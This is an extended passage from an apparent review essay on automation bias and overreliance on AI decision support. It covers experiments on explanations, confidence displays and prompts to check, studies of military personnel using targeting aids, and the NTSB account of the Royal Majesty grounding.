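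### Visible workings

The most direct remedy for opacity is to show people a model simple enough to understand completely. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices, most of them using a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds the results. Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Every version predicted the same price for a given apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

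In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so the display helped them understand it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, yet they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who did not.

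This is surprising, because the formula showed how much the model added for each bathroom, which was a clue to what had gone wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had overwhelmed people, and their later experiments support this. In the fourth, some participants also saw text pointing out the odd combination of rooms, and among them, people who saw a formula corrected the mistake about as well as people who did not. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the eight-feature formula, the most detailed display, did worst on several measures.

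Participants seem to have paid less attention to the apartment when they could see the formula. Even when the text drew their attention back to the apartment, seeing the formula gave them no advantage. But every participant could see all eight features of each apartment, including its bedrooms and bathrooms, and so could notice the problem without knowing anything about the model. The experiments therefore tested the claim about opacity in the case where it is weakest. The participants in the first experiment were also online workers paid a flat $2.50, so they had little reason to study a formula.

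### Reasons for a single output

Few users could follow the whole formula of a large neural network, so developers more often explain one output at a time. Several early experiments concluded that such explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, as in three of their examples:

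| Task | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

People would have scored highest by accepting every output. An explanation that led them to accept more outputs would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them judge which outputs were right.

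Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases where the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or justified an answer to a logic question in a few sentences.

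People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations produced no significant further gain. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept the recommendation in both cases.

The highlighting may explain part of this. One beer review opened with a favourable sentence but ended unfavourably. If the program highlighted only the words that supported its "positive" verdict, a reader could easily stop after the opening sentence. In a pilot experiment with 150 people, the rise in acceptance of wrong advice was less pronounced when the program also highlighted words that pointed to the opposite verdict. But overall accuracy was better when it highlighted only supporting words, so the opposing highlights may also have led people to doubt correct advice.

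Researchers have found similar problems with clinicians. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. In one of them, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists AI suggestions for mammograms, sometimes with heatmaps that marked the areas each suggestion was based on. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest of the image. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the beer reviews.

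Changing the amount of detail in explanations does not reliably solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and found that the explanations with the least information misled them most when the AI was wrong. In a personnel selection task with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations made the task more mentally demanding. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tried four kinds of explanation with 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, but the variety did not significantly improve their detection of wrong recommendations.

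Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. However, their review cannot show how often this happens. Their search for studies of automation bias and overreliance probably favoured experiments in which something went wrong, and they excluded conference proceedings, where Bansal's experiments appeared.

### Trust without better judgement

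Jones and colleagues varied whether students learned that an adviser had been wrong, but nobody could see how the adviser worked. Two experiments from 2026 instead varied whether people saw explanations, and gave no one feedback during the task. If explanations can replace feedback as a way of judging a system, these experiments should have shown it.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge, with an AI's help, whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The original AI was 98% accurate and made too few errors to study, so the researchers altered its input data until half of its advice was wrong.

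Over the 12 tasks, participants on average gave up a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer after right advice 0.6 times. Explanations did not noticeably protect people from being misled. The correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

Matschak and colleagues then examined how transparent each participant felt the AI to be. Their statistical model divides the relation between this feeling and the number of harmful changes of answer into three parts:

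| Path from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater belief in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On their interpretation, understanding the AI's reasons helps a person resist wrong advice, but it also leads her to see the AI as competent and to feel less responsible herself, and these two effects together outweigh the benefit.

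The model is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, not feelings of transparency, competence or responsibility. Participants reported these feelings after the tasks, so someone who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify doing so. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Romeo and Conti review, also found some evidence against the path through responsibility. They stressed responsibility to some of the 93 people who chose job candidates with an AI's help, but this did not significantly change how thoroughly those people checked its recommendations.

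Trust can also change while reliance stays much the same. In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They received advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the students. Half of the participants saw the advice immediately, while the others saw it only after giving their own answer. About half of each group also saw explanations.

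Among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, those who saw explanations reported more trust (3.34 on a five-point scale) than those who did not (3.20). Among people who saw the advice immediately, those who saw explanations reported slightly less trust (3.09 against 3.25). The explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust than others but followed the AI about as often.

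Across all participants, the correlation between reported trust and agreement with the AI was 0.25, so trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. A hospital that judged explanations by asking staff how much they trusted the software would learn little about whether staff could recognise its mistakes.

### Confidence and known errors

Unlike an explanation, a confidence display gives no reasons, but it varies between outputs, so if the numbers are accurate, the user can see which outputs to doubt. This may be why Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations to a display of confidence. They also tried showing people reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and for only one answer when it was high. This did not significantly improve accuracy over the other kinds of explanation, although there was some sign that people's agreement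 with the AI moved in the right direction.

A confidence display is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) simulated two assistants for answering school science questions. One stated its confidence accurately. The other was overconfident, and the rule that generated its answers implies that when it displayed 80% confidence, its average chance of being correct was about 70%. The two displays look identical. Participants could have noticed the difference because they learned the right answer after every question, but a user without that feedback could not. A confidence display therefore does not remove the need for evidence about outcomes.

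Information about past errors can make users more careful without identifying which output is wrong. The people in Kupfer's hiring experiment put more effort into verification when the researchers had told them that the AI might make mistakes. Those who verified more also made more accurate decisions, but this may be because conscientious people are better at both.

People's first impressions of a system can have a lasting effect on how they judge and use it. Romeo and Conti report that Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether 116 people saw an AI's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the AI more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not correct these first impressions.

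A general warning or a bad first impression makes users rely less on all advice, whether right or wrong. To get better at telling right advice from wrong, users need to know where the errors occur, for example that most are in scans of dense tissue.

### Explanations that people can check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides the strongest support for explanations. They argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because people had little reason to use them. People can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or check the explanation, and they weigh the effort of each against the expected benefit. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

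Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this argument in experiments in which 731 people solved mazes. Suppose an AI names one of several exits as the right one. Without an explanation, a person can verify this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws a route, she only has to check whether it crosses a wall. This saves little time in a small maze, which she could solve in a few seconds anyway, but may save minutes in a large one. The researchers found that explanations reduced overreliance under suitable conditions, even though nothing forced people to think about them.

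A route makes checking more worthwhile because the check takes less effort and is more likely to reveal an error. Highlighted words in a review don't necessarily do either. The program's verdict can be wrong even if the word "delicious" influenced it exactly as the display indicates.

Explanations are unusually easy to check in mazes, because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. Some medical outputs are almost as easy to check. A box drawn around a suspected fracture, for example, shows the radiologist where to look. But if the software misses a fracture, it draws no box, and she has to search the whole image as she would without the software. Even good explanations of this kind may therefore prevent commission errors better than omission errors.

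### The average effect

In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks and compared separate groups of people. Haag measured the difference between groups in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring.

| Comparison | Average gain from explained advice |
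|---|---|
| Against no advice | 0.52 |
| Against advice without explanations | 0.09 |
| Against advice without explanations, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Against advice without explanations, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If task scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.52 would mean about 5 points and a gain of 0.09 less than 1 point. So most of the benefit came from the advice and very little from the explanations. The gain from explanations was largest in the studies with the most serious weaknesses, such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

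Haag also compared three types of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features had influenced the output, 0.07 for those that showed similar examples, and −0.02 for those that described what would have changed the output. These differences were not significant. The effect varied somewhat between studies, mostly because of a few unusual results, so a small average does not rule out a large benefit in a task such as the mazes.

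Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not prove that people had become better at judging advice. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 68 answers right. If an explanation raises those rates to 90% and 70%, their score rises to 72, although the gap between the rates is still 20 points. Haag analysed accuracy, not reliance, so the small average gain may partly reflect people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong.

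His comparison group, which got no explanations, also combined people who saw only the AI's answer with people who saw its confidence too. If confidence displays help, as they may have in Bansal's experiments, explanations would look less useful in studies where both groups saw the AI's confidence.

### Two readings of the weak results

People might follow wrong advice because they are inattentive, want to save effort or think well of machines, rather than because the system is opaque. If so, they would do the same even if they understood the system perfectly. The apartment experiments support this explanation. Participants understood the two-feature model well enough to predict its outputs, but this did not help them correct its mistakes. However, a note about the apartment removed the disadvantage of showing the formulas.

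Knowledge of the task can also protect people from a system's errors when knowledge of the system does not. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had 40 students evaluate loans with an AI's help. Students who were also given information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. This fits the findings on intensive-care physicians, who recognised extreme doses from what they already knew about the patient.

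A second reading is that the explanations did not make errors detectable, so the system remained opaque in the sense that matters. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the display listed the three facts about each student that best fitted the AI's prediction. If the AI wrongly predicted that a student would graduate, the display would list three facts in the student's favour, while an unpaid tuition bill might remain unhighlighted in the table of data. Users would see supporting reasons for right and wrong predictions alike, so the reasons would not help them tell which predictions to doubt. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations could not reveal systematic weaknesses in the AI.

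This second reading explains why results tend to improve when people see evidence that could count against an output. For example, they may see that a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall. Highlighting words that supported each verdict made Bansal's participants less inclined to accept wrong advice, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat. When people reported high trust in the AI, Srinivasan and Thomason gave them reasons it might be wrong, which reduced overreliance.

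The two readings apply to different tasks. Participants had the apartments, reviews and student records in full view, so they could judge the advice without knowing how the AI had produced it. In these tasks, inattention and saved effort probably explain more than opacity does. But with a five-year risk score, an explanation might expose an error that the user could not otherwise find, such as the software having used another patient's age. The experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because most of them used tasks that participants could attempt on their own.

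Like the experiments on following wrong advice, these were too short to show whether opacity makes people dependent over time. Matschak and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to explanations might even lead people to check less, and recommend longer studies to find out.

### Prompts to think and check

If inattention and saved effort explain much of the overreliance, making people think should reduce it more than giving them more information. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with cognitive forcing functions, interface features that interrupt quick acceptance. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others received the recommendation with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and another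 group had no AI.

Compared with the simpler displays, the forcing functions significantly reduced people's reliance on the AI when it was wrong, and people did about equally well with either when it was right. The forcing functions revealed nothing about how the AI worked, so this result supports the first reading. They also have a practical drawback, because people trusted and preferred the simpler displays, which took less effort to use. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, and they are probably not the users who most need a prompt.

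Later experiments had mixed results on whether it helps people to answer before seeing the system's answer. In the third apartment experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Spillner and colleagues cite a trial in which veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

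In their own experiment, Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. People who had to answer first accepted more wrong advice, with or without explanations. If a typical participant would accept 40% of wrong predictions when she saw them immediately, the estimated effect implies that she would accept about 51% after answering first.

Agreement between the user and the AI may explain this. These participants were right about 67% of the time before seeing the advice, and the AI was right 73% of the time, so its advice would often have matched their first answers. Each match may have made the AI look competent and its advice harder to reject when it later differed from their answers. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) describe something similar among doctors reading heart recordings and scans. Those who answered first tended either to hold on to their answer or to become complacent about the AI,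 depending on whether its advice confirmed their answer.

The difference from Buçinca's result could also come from the tasks. The participants who predicted students' careers had no money at stake, and all saw the same four wrong predictions, so a few misleading cases could have had a large influence. Spillner's experiment tested only the requirement to answer first, so it does not show whether a delay or advice on request would have reduced overreliance.

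In a study by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors sometimes accepted an AI's wrong diagnosis even after making their own. For each of 30 simulated patients, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

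These doctors received evidence after every case, and their reliance followed their trust. But the accuracy of the simulated AI did not systematically change during the session. If a doctor's trust rose after several good recommendations in a row, she was responding to evidence, but the streak may have been luck. A user can avoid dependency and still be poorly calibrated from one case to the next.

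Srinivasan and Thomason showed users with low trust reasons for the AI's recommendation, and users with high trust reasons against it. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Inserting a pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce underreliance.

The results are promising but preliminary. The doctors' experiments had only 20 people in each group, and "up to" refers to the best result. The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the software. In the experiments, people rated their trust after every case, which few hospitals would accept. Estimates based on how people used the system were not accurate enough to identify when trust was especially high or low.

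## Experiments with soldiers and officers

Armed forces use decision support to identify aircraft, sort intelligence and propose targets. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may kill people, so she has a strong reason to check it. But she may have only seconds to do so, and if her only other evidence is sensor data that the system has already processed, the check may be unlikely to find an error.

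RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes reports about Gospel, software that the Israeli army uses to propose targets. According to media sources, an analyst merely confirms each target before a commander approves or rejects it. The army says it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's. The commander has a second source of evidence only if analysts reach their own conclusions instead of just confirming what the software proposes.

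Legal scholars such as Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that these systems could distort human judgement about targets. Many of these scholars expect operators to approve whatever the system recommends, but until recently hardly anyone had tested this on military personnel.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) began with the general public in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, testing 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are suitable participants because relatively junior personnel would do such work, and there is no reason to expect junior personnel to do it differently from civilians.

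After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds. They then answered and usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", after which they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. They also randomised whether the recommendation was right, so both kinds of adviser were right only about half the time, whatever the description.

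Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. They switched more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how reliance varied with knowledge of AI. They built an index from 0 to 1 using a short quiz and questions about exposure to AI and experience of using it. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch after 20% of AI recommendations, those with moderate scores after 25%, and those with the highest scores after 16%. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better balance among those who know a lot.

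There is little evidence for the top of this curve. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% figure also seems to apply to a score of 1, which no participant had. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the coefficients imply a rate of about 19%, close to the rate for people who knew nothing.

Switching is also right when it corrects a wrong answer. Among participants who had done worst in practice, the accuracy of corrections prompted by the algorithm rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledgeable people make better use of advice, but knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways.

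The experiment bears on only one of Burrell's sources of opacity, the user's lack of technical training. Even participants who knew a great deal about AI could not see how this adviser worked. They knew only what the researchers told them about its testing. Those with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more often when the researchers described the algorithm as well tested, while the description mattered less to those with below-average trust.

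### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, then repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 of its cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

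| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer when the AI was right, as a share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

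The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 3.9% figure understates how often they did so, because it appears to count all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The predicted rate of 8.3% covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

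The last row of the table is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, but it probably doesn't show aversion. By this measure, both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets did no better than the public. But the AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the 44.4% of all rounds counted as rejections of right advice is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. In most of these rounds, the cadet had probably already given the right answer, so there was no advice to reject. A better measure would include only rounds in which right advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

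Military training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but so may other differences between them and the public sample. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and received a small amount of course credit. They were also much better at the task during practice, when the public did little better than guessing.

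The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, trust in AI, background in AI, age and sex. None of these factors significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets knew more about AI, but this does not account for their advantage, which weakens the case that knowledge of AI protects people. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft than the adjustment allows for.

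The cadets' response to the adviser's description is more relevant to opacity. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, although they could see no more of how it worked. But the evidence of testing was only a claim, and it was misleading in this experiment because the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. Soldiers who respond sensibly to test results therefore still depend on other people to report those results accurately.

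### Approving a strike

Identifying an aircraft has a right answer, but approving a strike also requires judging how much harm to civilians is acceptable. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments on such decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real targeting support system and tested how its recommendations affected participants' decisions. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan, in which military personnel would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts.

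In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results of the study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if they expected many civilian casualties or much damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

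The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. It adds that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes these features as three items of source data shown with a proposed strike. If so, participants received evidence about the target rather than an explanation of the software's calculations.

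Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the effects. Participants could show aversion to the system and still approve most of the strikes it proposed, for example if they approved 70% of its proposals and 80% of those made by officers. As in the Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, comparing human and machine advice cannot show whether people give too much weight to both.

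It also cannot show that the aversion was unjustified. A participant who knows that experienced officers make fewer errors than new software should prefer the officers. The preference is a mistake only if the system is at least as reliable as the officers and the participant has reason to know it.

The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. It could have helped participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, or made them more comfortable with all of them, as Bansal's explanations for reviews did. The finding of more thoughtful evaluation favours the first possibility, but stronger evidence would come from giving participants proposals with deliberate flaws, such as an outdated address, and counting how many noticed the flaws with and without the information.

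### Labels that made no difference

Officers in training can also ignore a system when it is right. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each officer controlled a simulated gun while watching 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, and had to decide whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels, like those of image-recognition software, that named the objects on the screen correctly or incorrectly.

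The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted what they could see for themselves, and note that the instructions had warned participants that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment did not detect.

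Participants could not always judge the clips correctly by eye. In one set, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. At the higher video resolution, the published coefficients imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors, but the trainees apparently made little use of it. Underreliance would then have led to simulated deaths, as overreliance does when a label is wrong.

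### Whether soldiers defer

These experiments contradict the claim that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. Cadets resisted most wrong advice, Israeli personnel preferred human sources, and Australian trainees seem to have ignored the labels. It is harder to say whether the experiments contradict reports from actual wars.

The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine into Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants. According to the outlet's sources, Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians and "AI did most of the work" that people had previously done to incriminate them. The Israeli army denied that a kill list existed. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites later Washington Post reporting and concludes that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. On this view, Lavender's use reflected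 the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

The disagreement matters because different people defer to the system in each account. NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives a percentage for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. If commanders order their staff to treat everyone above a certain percentage as a target, an operator who approves all of them is following an order. She may have no bias toward machines, and would then appear sceptical in an experiment that let her decide for herself.

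The simulations also lacked the conditions under which people usually become complacent. The cadets' survey gave them no competing task and took a median of 12 minutes, less time than complacency took to develop in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment. Participants in the aircraft and video experiments did not spend weeks with a system that was nearly always right, and they had no superior waiting for the next target.

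Workload could matter even more. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that proposes 50 a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Her willingness to reject a single proposal in a survey is weak evidence of how closely she would read the fortieth proposal in a shift.

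But simulations also leave out the fear of killing the wrong people, which may make soldiers more careful in real operations than in a survey. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers could run exercises that last several days, give staff realistic competing work, and insert known errors at a realistic rate. If staff caught as many errors on the last day as on the first, even with a commander pressing for results, that would be strong evidence against the claim about deference.

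The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a system's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, similarly argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She describes F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

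The pilots' reliance is reasonable because the navy has tested the launch system extensively under conditions that vary little. Targeting software, by contrast, has to work against opponents who hide, deceive and change their habits. Kahn thinks armed forces can still manage the risk well, since they control how their personnel train and how they test and use equipment. Wood's proposal that soldiers act as handlers of opaque systems depends on the same control.

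In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes evaluating the whole arrangement of people, data, software and institutions by whether it represents the situation intelligibly, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. The feedback criterion comes closest to a test for dependency, because an organisation that never learns which strikes were mistaken cannot adjust its reliance, however sceptical its officers are.

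### Rejection or dependency

If opacity leads some users to reject a system, it does not always turn trust into dependency. When users cannot judge a recommendation, their decision probably depends on what happens if they refuse it. In the Israeli experiments, refusing a strike caused no civilian deaths, and aversion was strongest when approving the strike would have caused the most. But an air-defence crew that refuses to fire may be hit by a missile, a danger that the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had to consider.

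*What is Human in Judgment?* also cites research finding that people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. This would favour rejecting a system's recommendation to strike and accepting a recommendation not to, and an omission error could then feel like caution. No experiment described here varied the consequences of refusal while keeping the recommendation the same, so this explanation remains untested.

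Users' own evidence also affects whether they accept a system's advice. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, where less of the aircraft was visible. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen and seem to have paid little attention to the labels. Opacity should therefore make users more likely to accept advice when they have little evidence of their own and refusal looks dangerous, and more likely to reject it when they can judge for themselves or refuse safely.

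Accepting or rejecting a system can be well or poorly calibrated. An officer who rejects a system until she sees good test results is responding to evidence, and the Israeli participants' aversion shrank when they received more information. An officer is not responding to evidence if she would reject a system however many tests it passed, or accept it however many it failed.

Test results may be less help with software that proposes strategies, because an original plan may resemble nothing in the system's test record. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, raises the question of how commanders could justifiably trust an AI whose best plans are too original for them to understand. A commander could reasonably reject such a plan and lose a battle as a result.

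Armed forces can also come to depend on a system that their members distrust. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If a headquarters kept only those 20 people and the software deteriorated, they could not maintain the pace by hand, even if they understood what had gone wrong. They would have to accept worse recommendations or attack far fewer targets.

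Aversion among individual officers would also not necessarily reduce the army's reliance. If they rejected half of the 50 daily proposals in Shereshevsky's example, they would still approve more than 9,000 targets a year, compared with the 100 that the traditional process found.

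## Accident and inquiry reports

Accident and inquiry reports describe people who worked with a system for months or years and had much to lose from its errors. The soldiers and officers in the experiments described above used an unfamiliar system for only minutes, and their mistakes killed no one. Investigators can also demand documents and testimony, so they often learn what a system's makers knew and what they told its users.

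### The Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

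The ship had left Bermuda at noon the day before. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current, which pushed the ship off its route by an average of about half a mile an hour.

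The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps. It then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. The receiver could also trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the mark, because they expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank positions or none. The map on the main console therefore looked the same as before.

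The officers relied on an alarm that could not detect that the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. After the switch, the receiver used the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

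Earlier GPS failures had been easy to notice because the map jumped around and the alarm usually sounded. The officers had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned, so they did adjust their reliance when they could see a failure. But they probably also came to expect from these episodes that a GPS failure would always be obvious.

They had plenty of other evidence on this voyage:

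| Evidence | What the officers did |
|---|---|
| "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS receiver, throughout the voyage | Read positions from the same screen every hour without noticing the letters |
| Positions from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land | Treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| An alarm for shallow water | Left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
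| The buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane, due at about 19:00 | Took a radar target for the buoy without seeing it; it was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away |
| A yellow light and high red lights, reported by lookouts from about 20:30 | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| The next buoy in the lane, which never appeared | Told the ship's master that they had seen it |
| Blue and white water ahead, reported shortly after 22:10 | Acknowledged the report and did nothing |

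The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart could not reveal the GPS's error. He also asked them repeatedly whether they had seen the buoys, which would have been independent evidence of the ship's position. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, falsely said yes. He had relied on the GPS to dismiss the missing buoy, which was evidence that the GPS was wrong. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought that the radar might have failed to show the buoy.

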